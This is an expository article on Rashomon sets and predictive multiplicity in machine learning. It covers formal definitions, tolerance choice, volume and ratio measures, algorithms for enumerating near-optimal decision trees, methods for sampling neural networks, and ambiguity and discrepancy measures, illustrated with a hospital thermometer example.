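# Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity as formal models of underspecification

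## What a Rashomon set is and what underspecification means

In machine learning, a Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given kind that fit a dataset almost as well as the best model of that kind. These sets are often large, and two models in the same set can be equally accurate overall yet make opposite predictions about the same person. A related concept is underspecification. A training process is underspecified when it can return many distinct models that perform equally well in testing, so that the test results give no reason to prefer the one it happened to return.

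Researchers developed the theory for predictors, which are models that map an input to a label or a number, but it may also apply to objectives. An agent that learns from reward may come to pursue any of several goals that fit its training equally well, and the failure called goal misgeneralization looks like an instance of this. How closely this resembles multiplicity among predictors depends on the exact definitions.

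### A case with two thermometers

Suppose a hospital wants to flag patients who have an infection, using two temperature readings from each patient, one from the ear and one from the forehead. Its training data are the records of 1,000 past patients, with both readings and the eventual diagnosis. The hospital considers only rules that take a weighted average of the two readings and flag the patient if the average exceeds 38 °C. The weight may be entirely on one reading or split between the two in any proportion. These infinitely many rules make up the hypothesis class, which is the set of models that a learning procedure may choose from.

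The procedure needs a score to choose among them. A loss function measures how bad each prediction is. The simplest, 0-1 loss, is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. A model's average loss on the training data is its empirical risk, which under 0-1 loss is its training error rate.

Suppose both readings fall on the same side of 38 °C for 990 of the patients. Every rule in the class gives the same answer for these patients, because an average of two numbers on the same side of 38 is also on that side. Say that answer is wrong for 50 of them. The weights affect the answer only for the other ten patients, who have one reading above 38 °C and one below. If the ear reading gives the right answer for six of the ten, the ear-only rule makes 54 errors (5.4%) and the forehead-only rule makes 56 (5.6%). Every rule in the class has an error rate between 5.0% and 6.0%. Now suppose a new patient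 has a reading of 38.6 °C in the ear and 37.4 °C on the forehead. The ear-only rule flags her and the forehead-only rule does not, and the records give very little reason to trust one rule over the other.

Held-out testing, the standard check, does not settle the choice between the two models. It scores a model on cases not used in training, normally a random sample from the same source. Roughly one held-out patient in a hundred will again have readings on both sides of the line, so the two error rates will again lie within about a percentage point of each other. *Why are there many equally good models?* (Parikh, 2026) gives the textbook regression version. When two predictors have a correlation of about 0.99, models that use mainly one, mainly the other or a blend reach almost the same squared error, and a small change in the data can shift the weight from one predictor to the other.

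### The formal definition and its variants

Write F for the hypothesis class, L(f) for the empirical risk of a model f, and f₀ for the baseline model, here the model in F with the lowest empirical risk. For a tolerance ε of zero or more, the Rashomon set is

R(ε) = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f₀) + ε }

*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defines the Rashomon set this way, and *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) calls the same object the ε-level set. In the hospital example, the set contains every rule in the class when ε = 0.01, whatever the diagnoses of the ten awkward patients. When ε = 0.001, it excludes the forehead-only rule if the ear-only rule is the best in the class. Membership also depends on which rules are in the class. If the hospital had allowed cut-offs other than 38 °C, there might have been a better rule,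 and some of the old members might then have fallen outside the tolerance.

The baseline can be a reference model instead of the best-fitting model. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) use a reference model that the analyst fixes in advance, such as a flowchart that an emergency room already uses to predict the severity of injuries. Fixing it beforehand keeps the benchmark independent of the sample, which simplifies the statistics. If the reference model is in the class, the set around it also contains the whole set around the best model, because the reference model's risk is at least as high as the best model's.

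Some authors change the threshold instead. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) multiplies the best objective value by 1 + ε, whereas the definition above adds ε. If the best error rate is 5.4%, adding a tolerance of 0.01 admits models with error rates up to 6.4%, while multiplying by 1.01 admits them only up to 5.454%, which on 1,000 records leaves only exact ties. Semenova and colleagues also describe an "anchored" set, which contains every model below a fixed level of risk, without reference to a best model. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), which reviews 80 papers on the subject, gives a broader definition. It places two models in the same Rashomon set if they differ by less than a fixed threshold on every performance metric that matters, of which accuracy may be one. This is closer to how developers choose models, but a first model can be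 close enough to a second, and the second to a third, while the first and third are too far apart.

Everything above concerns risk on the available data. Users care about true risk, the expected loss over the population the data came from. Substituting true risk for L defines a Rashomon set for the population, but as Semenova and colleagues point out, nobody can inspect that set directly because the population distribution is unknown. Chance in the sample may put a model in the empirical set or keep it out.

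The usual remedy is to widen the tolerance. Fisher and colleagues add 2B√(ln(3/δ)/2n) to ε, where n is the number of cases, B bounds the difference in loss between a model and the reference on any one case, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With 0-1 loss and δ = 0.05, this adds about 0.09 for 1,000 cases and 0.009 for 100,000. For the hospital, an addition of nine percentage points is too large to be useful because it exceeds the error rate itself. Fisher and colleagues concede that the intervals they derive this way are too wide for practical use, but they value the result as a justification for the empirical estimate. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) gives a similar guarantee for the set as a whole: with a suitably enlarged tolerance, the estimated set contains the population set with high probability. Stronger results are possible for narrower problems. For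 sequences of linear regressions that add one variable at a time, with normally distributed errors, Cui and Yang (2026), in *Model Selection and Averaging*, construct confidence sets that bracket a true-risk Rashomon set from inside and outside. They also show that the set can have gaps if the variables enter in an arbitrary order, so models with four and seven variables may qualify while those with five and six do not.

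### How large the tolerance should be

Marx and colleagues advise setting ε just large enough that the set probably includes the model that would perform best in deployment. They reject ε = 0, which keeps only the models that fit the training data best, because a model with slightly higher training error may well perform better in deployment. They suggest estimating ε by resampling the data or from theoretical bounds on the gap between training and true error.

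Much applied work sets the tolerance at 1%. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) instead used a statistical criterion in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. They trained 50 copies of each of several image classifiers on five medical datasets, took the most accurate copy as the baseline, and found the error rate at which another model's confidence interval would stop overlapping the baseline's. This tolerance grows with the baseline's error and the confidence level, and shrinks with more test cases. On 156 breast ultrasound images, the best copy of one network had an error rate of 9.6% and the boundary was 21.8%. On 3,421 images of blood cells, the same type of network had an error rate of 0.7% and a boundary of 1.4%. By this criterion, a 1% tolerance would be far too strict for the ultrasound images and slightly too loose for the blood cells.

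Even so, whether models are "statistically indistinguishable" depends on the test. Interval overlap is a lenient criterion, as Lockfisch and colleagues acknowledge. For one network on abdominal CT scans, it separated only two of the 50 copies from the best. McNemar's test, which compares two models case by case and so has more power to tell them apart, left 12.2% of the other copies indistinguishable from the best on the test images.

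A third approach is to tune ε for a particular purpose. In an experiment on active learning, where the models' disagreements determine which cases to label next, *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) reports that the average test accuracy of the set's members rose as ε increased to 0.016, because the set gained useful variety, and then fell as poor models entered. There is no reason to think the same value would suit any other task.

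### From Breiman to underspecification

The term comes from the statistician Leo Breiman, whose essay "The Two Cultures" (2001) named the "Rashomon Effect" after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. His main example was choosing the best five of 30 candidate variables for a regression. There are about 140,000 ways to choose them, and many of the resulting equations typically have an error within 1.0% of the lowest. He gave three imaginary equations of this kind, and only one variable appeared in more than one of them. He also reported that training a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights produced 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

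Breiman quoted statisticians who had remarked on the Rashomon effect in 1989, and did not claim to have discovered it. He used it to argue against the "data modelers", one of his two cultures, who fitted a simple equation and then read it as a description of how nature had produced the data. He objected that if a colleague could fit a different equation just as well, neither of them was justified in reading their equation that way. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, endorses the objection but uses the effect to dispute another of his theses, that accurate models must be complicated. She argues that where very many models are good, some of them are likely to be simple.

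Fisher and colleagues formalized this observation. They wanted to know how much a prediction depends on a given variable, such as race in a model of criminal reoffending, and realized that the answer for a single fitted model might just reflect the analyst's choices. They therefore defined the set of near-optimal models and looked for the lowest and highest reliance on the variable within it. In *Revisiting Rashomon*, D'Amour (2021) connects this work to his own on underspecification in large neural networks. He compares the problem to a lack of identification in causal inference, where several causal models can be compatible with the same observations. He noticed only after finishing his work on underspecification that Breiman's 100 runs had been a small version of the same experiment.

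### Four claims that come apart

Researchers have used the word "Rashomon" for four different claims: that many good models exist, that they predict differently, that they rely on different features, and that they behave differently when conditions change. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for another.

A Rashomon set can be very large even when its models make almost identical predictions. The definition counts models regardless of what they predict, so a rule that puts 50% of its weight on the ear reading and one that puts 51% on it are separate members of the set, even if they give the same answer for every patient on record. For this reason, Semenova and colleagues introduce a separate count of distinct patterns of prediction.

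Marx and colleagues say that a problem exhibits predictive multiplicity if some model in the Rashomon set contradicts the baseline model on at least one training case. Because a single case is enough, they add two measures of severity, ambiguity and discrepancy. The conflict can be severe even at ε = 0. They construct a dataset of 100 points on which four linear classifiers tie for the highest accuracy, each wrong on a different quarter of the points. Any two of them disagree on 50 points, and all four never agree on any point. Hsu and Calmon (2022), who repeated Breiman's neural-network exercise on three modern classification tasks, treat predictive multiplicity as one facet of the Rashomon effect.

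Breiman was concerned with models that rely on different features, which they can do without making conflicting predictions. If the ten awkward patients were deleted from the hospital's records, the ear-only and forehead-only rules would agree on every remaining case while using different instruments. Models can also rely on the same features and still make conflicting predictions. If the hospital may vary the cut-off, an ear-only rule at 38.0 °C and another at 38.2 °C use the same information but conflict over anyone whose reading lies between the two.

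The remaining claim concerns distribution shift, a difference between the distribution of inputs in training and in later use. Suppose the hospital moves its temperature check to the entrance in winter, and cold air lowers the forehead readings. The forehead-only rule begins to miss infections while the ear-only rule works as before, although the two performed almost equally well on the old records. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) addresses this kind of divergence. It calls a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors with equally strong held-out performance. Unlike the definition of the Rashomon set, this one is based on held-out performance rather than training fit. It also covers only models that the pipeline could return, whereas a hypothesis class may contain many good models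 that no training run would reach.

The model a training run reaches depends partly on its seed, the number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing only the seed is the easiest way to draw several models from a Rashomon set, and it is how Lockfisch and colleagues produced their 50 copies. This method samples only the part of the set that the training procedure tends to produce.

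Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning procedure tend to select one well-fitting model over another. If the hospital's procedure added a small penalty on the sum of the squared weights, it would tend to split the weight evenly between ear and forehead, since an even split minimises that sum. If this tendency were strong enough, every run would return nearly the same rule, however large the Rashomon set. D'Amour and colleagues also use the term for the assumptions a trained predictor carries into new cases. The two senses are easy to confuse because a bias in the procedure is one source of the assumptions in the predictor.

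A model can perform poorly after a distribution shift even if its training pipeline is not underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink surgeons had used to mark suspicious lesions. The ink reflected the surgeons' judgment, so the most accurate predictor on the training distribution had to use it and was bound to perform worse on unmarked lesions. Retraining with a new random seed would reproduce this fault, whereas in an underspecified pipeline only some of the retrained models would have it.

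## How large the set is and how its members are found

### Volume, ratio and pattern ratio

The simplest measure of a Rashomon set's size is the Rashomon volume. In a finite class, this is the number of models in the set. In a continuous class, such as all weightings of two thermometers, it is the length, area or higher-dimensional volume that the set occupies, and an analyst may weight some regions more heavily than others. Semenova and colleagues divide this by the volume of the whole class to get the Rashomon ratio, the share of the class that lies in the set. Their pattern Rashomon ratio is the number of distinct patterns of predictions that models in the set produce on the training cases, divided by the number that models in the whole class can produce.

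Suppose the hospital uses only the ear reading and picks a cut-off from 37.1, 37.2 and so on up to 38.0 °C, which makes ten rules. It has records of two healthy patients, with readings of 37.15 and 37.25, and two infected patients, with readings of 37.95 and 38.55. Every cut-off from 37.3 to 37.9 classifies all four correctly, and the other three rules make at least one mistake. At ε = 0, the set therefore has a volume of 7 and a ratio of 0.7. But all seven rules make the same predictions, and the ten rules together produce four patterns, so the pattern ratio is 0.25. Changing the list of cut-offs changes the three measures differently:

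| Cut-offs in the class | Volume | Ratio | Pattern ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.1 to 38.0 in steps of 0.1 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 37.01 to 38.00 in steps of 0.01 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 37.1 to 47.0 in steps of 0.1 | 7 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

The finer scale multiplies the volume by ten but adds no new behaviour. The 90 extra cut-offs in the last row are useless, but they enlarge the class and so cut the ratio to a tenth. They add only one new pattern, in which the hospital flags nobody, so the pattern ratio barely changes. A reported ratio therefore means little without knowing which class it was calculated for.

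In an infinite class, the ratio also depends on the probability distribution the analyst chooses over the models. Coupkova and Boutin (2024), in *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets*, define the ratio as the probability that a model drawn at random from the class is good, and acknowledge that the choice of distribution is largely arbitrary. In one of their examples, a linear classifier separates two bell-shaped clouds of points, each with a standard deviation of one. The ratio approaches 1 as the clouds move far apart. It is lowest when their centres are about two units apart, at roughly 0.36 in one dimension and 0.18 in two.

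For two-layer neural networks on a small iris flower dataset, they derive a lower bound of about 10⁻¹⁰ on the Rashomon ratio. They call this encouraging compared with the ratios of about 10⁻³⁹ that Semenova and colleagues considered large for decision trees. The comparison is weak because the two figures come from different model classes, datasets and sampling methods.

### Many parameter settings, one function

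Measuring volume in a model's parameter space is often convenient, but it can mislead when many parameter settings compute the same function. A rule that flags a patient when twice the ear reading exceeds 76 is the same as one that flags a patient when the reading exceeds 38, but the two are different points in parameter space. Coupkova and Boutin remove this duplication for linear classifiers by treating all rescaled copies of a classifier as one point on a sphere.

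Semenova and colleagues give the example of a model that includes a person's age in both years and days. Raising one coefficient and lowering the other in proportion leaves every prediction unchanged, so a single function corresponds to an infinite line of coefficient settings. Neural networks have a similar redundancy. In a common type, each hidden unit passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero, so multiplying a unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten does not change the output. A large volume in parameter space may therefore consist mostly of copies of the same functions.

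The pattern ratio avoids the problem, since models that make the same predictions count once. But Hsu and Calmon (2022) point out in *Rashomon Capacity* that the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of cases. The ratio also stops being informative for very flexible classes, such as neural networks large enough to memorize their training data. Semenova and colleagues show that as a class grows, its pattern ratio approaches the share of all possible labellings of the n training cases that contain at most εn errors. For 100 cases and ε = 0.05, that share is about 6 × 10⁻²³, whether the labels follow a clear rule or are random.

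### An exact volume for linear regression

For linear regression there is a formula for the volume in parameter space. Ridge regression chooses the weights w that minimize the total squared error plus C times the sum of the squared weights, where C sets the strength of the penalty. Write X for the table of predictors, with one row per case and p columns, and ŵ for the best weights. Semenova and colleagues show that the Rashomon set is an ellipsoid centred on ŵ:

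(w − ŵ)ᵀ(XᵀX + CI)(w − ŵ) ≤ ε

Its volume is

(πε)^(p/2) / Γ(p/2 + 1) × ∏ᵢ 1/√(σᵢ² + C)

Here I is the identity matrix, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The σᵢ are the singular values of X, which measure how much the cases vary along p perpendicular directions. If the cases vary a lot along one direction, a small change in the weights along it alters many predictions and soon pushes the loss past the tolerance, so the ellipsoid is narrow in that direction.

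With 1,000 patients, two standardized temperature readings and no penalty, both values of σ² would be 1,000 if the readings were uncorrelated, and the set would be a circle. With a correlation of 0.99, the values are 1,990 and 10, and the set is an ellipse about 14 times as long as it is wide, with seven times the circle's area. Its long axis is the direction in which one weight rises as the other falls. If the correlation were perfect, one value would be zero and the area would be infinite unless C were positive.

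The formula does not contain the outcomes, so for a fixed ε the set has the same volume however well the predictors explain them. Semenova and colleagues note that ridge regression is unusual in this respect. The outcomes do affect the volume if the tolerance is a percentage of the best loss, as it is in their regression experiments.

### Whether a large set contains simple models

Rudin claims that when very many models are good, some of them are likely to be simple. This claim rests partly on a theorem by Semenova and colleagues about a complex class of models and a simpler class inside it. For example, the complex class could be all linear models, and the simpler class those with only a few non-zero coefficients, all of them whole numbers. The theorem's two main assumptions are that every model in the complex class's Rashomon set has a simple model within some distance δ of it, and that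 the loss is smooth, so that moving a distance δ from one model to another changes the loss by at most Kδ for some constant K.

The proof is a packing argument that fits as many non-overlapping balls of radius δ as possible inside the Rashomon set. By the first assumption, each ball contains a simple model. Because the balls do not overlap, these models are all different, so the set contains at least as many simple models as balls. A larger set generally has room for more balls. Standard learning theory then bounds the gap between each simple model's training loss and its true loss, and this bound depends only on the complexity of the simple class. Without smoothness the argument fails, because a simple model could be close to a good complex one and still have a much higher loss. The 0-1 loss is not smooth in this sense, since it jumps at the decision boundary.

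The theorem's guarantee depends mainly on the assumption about neighbours. If the best complex model has a simple neighbour within δ, then some simple model has a loss at most Kδ above the best, however small the Rashomon set is. A larger set raises the number of simple models that the theorem guarantees, but size alone doesn't guarantee any, because a large set could lie in a part of the class that has no simple models.

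Semenova and colleagues also give a version without neighbours, in which the simple class is a random sample of the complex one. If 1% of 100,000 models are good on the true distribution, a random sample of 526 is enough to guarantee, with 99% probability, that the best sampled model is nearly as good as the best overall. If only 0.1% are good, the sample must contain 5,156 models. They acknowledge that people don't choose simple models at random.

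The measured ratios are also far smaller than 0.1%. The estimates cover 38 classification datasets and use decision trees that classify each case with up to seven yes-or-no questions in a row, with a tolerance of five percentage points. The ratios described as large were around 10⁻³⁹ or 10⁻⁴⁰, so a random sample would need more than 10³⁹ trees to be likely to include a good one. The case for simple models therefore depends on those models being well spread through the complex class.

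The experiments give some indirect support. Semenova and colleagues ran five standard learning algorithms, from logistic regression to random forests, on the same datasets. Where the ratio was large, the five had training accuracies within about five percentage points of one another, and all did about as well on test data. On some datasets, however, the algorithms performed alike even though the measured ratio was small, so similar performance suggests a large set but does not prove it.

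They also examined how the set changes as the class becomes more complex. For the 38 classification datasets they increased the depth of the trees from one to seven, and for 14 regression datasets they increased the degree of a polynomial from one to eight. They then plotted the size of the set on a logarithmic scale against the lowest training loss in each class, using the ratio for the trees and the volume for the polynomials. As complexity increases, the loss first falls while the set's measured size stays roughly level or grows. Then the loss hardly changes while the measured size drops steeply. The resulting "Rashomon curve" is shaped like a capital gamma (Γ), and they found it in all 52 datasets.

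That count includes partial curves. Some easy datasets show only the vertical drop, because even the simplest trees fit them well. The ratio drops partly because, once the best loss has levelled off, the class grows much faster than the set of good trees. The set still grows, since the good trees of depth five are also good trees of depth six. The corner of the curve is more useful in practice, because choosing the class there requires only training data and gave test results as good as or better than those of the more complex classes.

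### Listing every good decision tree

To compare the models in the set, an analyst has to find them, because a ratio doesn't identify them. For small, interpretable classes, it is possible to find them all. Mata, Kanamori and Arimura (2022), in *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists*, did this for rule lists, which are chains of "if, else if, else" statements. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, they listed all 23,354 rule lists with at most three rules and an error rate within 15 percentage points of the best. This took about 1,000 seconds. An earlier method that searched for the best lists one at a time found 40 before reaching its 6,000-second limit.

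Decision trees are a harder case because 20 yes-or-no features allow about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees with up to four questions in a row. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presented TreeFARMS, an algorithm that finds every good tree without examining most of the others.

TreeFARMS scores each tree by its training error rate plus a penalty λ for each leaf (an endpoint where the tree makes a prediction). With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf is worthwhile only if it corrects at least 1% of the training cases. An existing optimizer first finds the lowest possible score, which TreeFARMS multiplies by 1 + ε to set the threshold for membership. If the lowest score is 0.20 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.22.

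The algorithm then builds trees from the top. A partial tree has some leaves that are final and others that may still split. The basic bound assumes that the unfinished leaves will add no errors. Suppose a partial tree has five leaves, and its final leaves misclassify 150 of 1,000 patients. No completion can score below 0.15 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.20, which is under the threshold, so the search continues.

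A second bound uses patients whose features are identical but whose diagnoses differ. Every tree gives such patients the same prediction and must be wrong about the smaller group. If the unfinished leaves contain 25 such unavoidable errors, the bound rises to 0.225. That exceeds the threshold of 0.22, so TreeFARMS discards the partial tree and all its extensions. Under a separate look-ahead rule, if the bound were 0.215, the tree itself might still qualify but none of its extensions could, because one more split would add at least 0.01 and take the bound over the threshold.

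An ordinary optimizer discards a branch as soon as it cannot beat the best tree found so far. Xin and colleagues replaced that test with the fixed threshold and turned off two other shortcuts that are safe when searching for one best tree but would remove near-optimal ones.

The search produces a graph of subproblems, each consisting of the cases that reach a given point in a tree. TreeFARMS works through this graph recursively. For each subproblem, it adds a leaf if the leaf's score is within the remaining budget. It then tries every feature as a split, skips any split whose two halves together must exceed the budget, and solves each half with the budget left over by the other half. It keeps every pair of left and right subtrees whose combined score is within the budget.

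The larger sets contain too many trees to store one by one. But the error rate on n cases can take only about n different values, so huge numbers of subtrees have the same score. TreeFARMS groups subtrees that solve the same subproblem with the same score and stores links between groups. If a left-hand group and a right-hand group each have 1,000 subtrees, a single link between them represents a million trees. An analyst can draw uniform random samples from this structure without unpacking it. On COMPAS, with λ = 0.005 and ε = 0.15, the set contained about 10¹² trees.

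Xin and colleagues also tested whether the usual ways of generating varied trees would have found the same set. On Monk2, a small benchmark, TreeFARMS found about 10⁸ trees in the Rashomon set in 46 seconds. In the same time, a Bayesian sampling method produced 488 distinct trees, and methods that fit trees to different subsets of the data produced about 20,000. Most of those trees were outside the Rashomon set. This matters beyond decision trees because repeated fitting, which found only a tiny part of the set here, is the standard way to explore model classes for which nobody can list the whole set.

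Some questions do not require a full list of a Rashomon set's members. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes methods that characterize the set's extremes without listing its members. For linear classifiers, for instance, an integer program can find the member whose predictions differ most often from the baseline's. SORTeD lists trees in order of score, so a user can stop once there are enough.

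### Trading certainty for speed

TreeFARMS and SORTeD become very slow and need a great deal of memory when there are many features. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) avoids these problems by changing the pruning test. TreeFARMS prunes according to how good a completion could possibly be, while the paper's algorithm, PRAXIS, prunes according to how good a completion a fast method can actually find. For each possible split, PRAXIS quickly builds one decent tree on either side, adds the two scores, and drops the split if the total exceeds the budget.

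The fast method, called a proxy, tries each feature as the next split, completes each tree greedily, keeps the most promising split and repeats the process further down. Its trees are usually but not always close to optimal, so a split whose proxy trees are slightly too poor may still lead to some good trees. To recover some of these, PRAXIS revises its budgets. It first gives the left side whatever budget the right side's proxy tree leaves over. If the search then finds a better tree on one side, PRAXIS adds the difference to the other side's budget and searches that side again, repeating this until it finds no further improvement.

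With this proxy, the running time is at most a polynomial multiple of the number of trees in the Rashomon set, whereas the exact methods may need exponential time for each tree they return. The table gives some of the running times that Heile and colleagues report for trees up to five questions deep, with λ = 0.02 and ε = 0.03. RESPLIT is an earlier approximate method. A dash means that a method exceeded 90 hours or 200 gigabytes of memory.

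| Dataset | Cases | Features | PRAXIS | TreeFARMS | SORTeD | RESPLIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 4,966 | 44 | 0.09 s | 65 s | 7 s | 12 s |
| Taxi | 1,224,158 | 27 | 1.2 s | 12.5 s | 6 min | 32 s |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | 35 s | – | 34 h | 43 min |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | 40 min | – | – | – |

Every tree PRAXIS returns is within the budget, so it can err only by missing trees that belong to the set. Heile and colleagues measured recall, the share of the true set that PRAXIS finds, on 22 datasets for which they could compute the whole set. With λ = 0.02, recall was 1.000 on 20 of them and at least 0.994 on the other two. With λ = 0.005, which allows larger trees, the lowest average recall was 0.984.

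These figures come from problems that an exact method can also solve. PRAXIS is most needed on problems like Higgs, where there is no complete list to compare against. The missing trees are also unlikely to be a random sample. Greedy methods tend to overlook features that help only in combination, so trees built on such combinations are more likely to be missed. Losing 1% of the trees would hardly affect an average over the set, but it could affect a worst case, such as the largest disagreement between any two members. However, Heile and colleagues give conditions under which PRAXIS is certain to recover a tree, and users can rerun it with a looser budget or a stronger proxy, though this takes more time.

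### Searching among neural networks

No comparable listing exists for neural networks, whose weights vary continuously. Researchers instead collect a sample of networks that meet the tolerance and call it an empirical Rashomon set. They find these networks mainly by retraining, adversarial weight perturbation or dropout.

When researchers retrain with new seeds, they discard the networks that fall outside the tolerance. The networks they find depend on which random choices the seed controls. Lockfisch and colleagues started each of their 1,500 training runs from a network pretrained on a large general image collection and randomized only its last layer. All copies of a given network therefore started with the same weights in every other layer, and fully random starts might have led to more varied results.

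Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, isolated these choices. They trained groups of 100 networks on five datasets. Within a group they varied only the initial weights, only the order of the data, or only the random masks of dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. In other groups they varied all three. On the three tabular datasets, varying the initial weights generally gave the fewest networks within the tolerance, and varying the data order usually gave the most. Yet the networks in the smaller sets often disagreed more in their predictions.

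The numbers differ because varying the initial weights produced a wider spread of accuracies than varying only the dropout masks. On a spoken-letter dataset, the standard deviations were 1.6 and 0.9 percentage points respectively. Apicella and colleagues measured the tolerance from the most accurate network in each group, so a wider spread leaves fewer networks within it. The count therefore depends on the training procedure and how lucky the best run was, as well as on the problem. Retraining also misses good networks that training rarely reaches. Whether training reaches regions in proportion to their volume is a separate question.

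Adversarial weight perturbation, which Hsu and Calmon introduced, starts with one trained network and one input. It adjusts the weights to push the prediction for that input towards each possible class in turn, while keeping the loss within the tolerance. Because it searches for conflicting models directly, it tends to find more conflict than other methods. But it has to repeat the search for each input and class, which takes a lot of computation. It can also miss good networks that are far from the starting network or separated from it by a region of high loss, so a conflicting model may exist even if the method fails to change a prediction.

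The method that takes the least computation applies dropout after training. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) randomly sets some of a trained network's weights to zero, or multiplies them by random numbers close to one. Each draw gives a new network with no further training, and the analyst keeps those that meet the tolerance ε. For ridge regression with uncorrelated, rescaled features, the probability that a draw qualifies is at least 1 − (1 + C)pM/ε, where p is the chance of dropping each weight and M is an upper limit on the sum of the squared weights. With C = 0, M = 1, ε = 0.1 and p = 0.01, at least 90% of the draws qualify. The guarantee for deep networks weakens quickly as layers are added, so in practice the analyst must check the loss of each draw.

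In tests on six small datasets, using networks with one hidden layer, dropout produced new models 29 to 306 times faster than retraining, not counting the time to train the first network. It also usually revealed more disagreement between models at the same loss. Adversarial weight perturbation revealed the most disagreement, but on the four datasets with recorded times it took over 1,000 times as long per model as dropout. Dropout may not keep its advantage over retraining in very large networks, where the models it produces can stay close to the original and retraining may find more variety. The paper therefore suggests retraining a few times and applying dropout to each resulting network.

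All three methods can show that a good model exists by producing it, but none can show that there are no others, so their estimates of how much a set's members disagree are lower limits. If 100 retrained networks all agree about a patient, an analyst can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of further runs would disagree. That limit applies only to networks the training procedure produces, and the Rashomon set may still contain many that disagree. TreeFARMS can certify that a set is small because it proves that every tree it skips is too poor to belong. Certifying this for neural networks would require a similar proof covering all the weight settings that the search never visited, and none of the three methods provides one.

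Random sampling from the whole class comes closer, but it estimates the ratio rather than the number of good models. Under a guarantee that Coupkova and Boutin prove, 18,445 independent draws are enough to estimate the ratio to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, provided the analyst can tell whether each drawn model is good. A set with a tiny ratio can still be very large. If one in ten billion of the 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees mentioned above were good, the set would contain 840 million trees.

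## Measuring how far equally good models disagree

The size of a Rashomon set does not determine how often its models disagree, so researchers also measure disagreement directly. Different measures can give very different results for the same models, because some count every case where at least one equally good model would give a conflicting prediction, while others count how often two typical models disagree.

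### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx and colleagues count the cases on which other members of the Rashomon set contradict the baseline model f₀. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one member contradicts it. Discrepancy is the largest share on which any single member contradicts it. For n cases x₁, …, xₙ,

Ambiguity: A(ε) = (1/n) Σᵢ max over f ∈ R(ε) of 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f₀(xᵢ)]

Discrepancy: D(ε) = max over f ∈ R(ε) of (1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f₀(xᵢ)]

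Here 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The formulas differ only in the order of the sum and the maximum. Ambiguity takes the maximum separately for each case, so the conflicting predictions can come from different models. For discrepancy, they must all come from one model, so discrepancy can never exceed ambiguity. In a lending system, ambiguity would be the share of applicants whose outcome depends on which good model the lender picked. Discrepancy would be the largest share of outcomes that could change if the lender swapped its model for another good one.

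The 100-point dataset mentioned earlier shows how far apart the two can be. Each point has two yes-or-no features, and 25 points have each combination of values. The correct label is positive when exactly one feature is 1. No straight line separates the positives from the negatives, so every linear classifier gets at least one group of 25 wrong. Four classifiers get only one group wrong:

| Features | Correct label | Classifier a | Classifier b | Classifier c | Classifier d |
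|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | − | − | − | − | + |
| (0, 1) | + | + | + | − | + |
| (1, 0) | + | + | − | + | + |
| (1, 1) | − | + | − | − | − |

With classifier a as the baseline and ε = 0, each of the other classifiers contradicts it on two groups, or 50 points, so discrepancy is 50%. Together they contradict it on all four groups (d on the first, c on the second, b on the third, and all three on the fourth), so ambiguity is 100%.

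Discrepancy has an upper limit that depends on the baseline's error rate. When two models give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. The number of cases on which f and f₀ disagree is therefore at most the number of errors f makes plus the number f₀ makes. Dividing by n, their rate of disagreement is at most L(f) + L(f₀). Every member of the Rashomon set has L(f) ≤ L(f₀) + ε, so

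D(ε) ≤ 2L(f₀) + ε

In the 100-point example, the right-hand side is 2 × 0.25 + 0 = 0.5, which equals the discrepancy. The example reaches the limit because no two of the four classifiers make the same mistake. Each mistake that two models share removes two potential disagreements. With the ear-only rule as the hospital's baseline and ε = 0.01, the limit is 2 × 5.4% + 1% = 11.8%, but the ear-only and forehead-only rules disagree on only 5.4% + 5.6% − 2 × 5.0% = 1% of patients because they share 50 errors in 1,000.

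Marx and colleagues conclude that analysts should use the most accurate baseline they can find, since a less accurate one allows more disagreement. Ambiguity has no comparable limit. Suppose that, for every training case, a class contains a model that differs from the baseline only on that case. Changing one answer adds at most 1/n to the error rate, so all these models qualify once ε reaches 1/n. Ambiguity is then 100%, even if the baseline makes no errors. A neural network large enough to memorize its training data comes close to this, so we learn little about the network from finding high ambiguity on its training cases.

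### Computing the two measures exactly

For linear classifiers, Marx and colleagues compute both measures with integer programs, which are optimization problems where some variables must be whole numbers. The program for discrepancy has a variable for each case that equals 1 if the new classifier agrees with the baseline and 0 if it does not. The solver searches for the weights that minimize the sum of these variables while keeping the error rate within ε of the baseline's.

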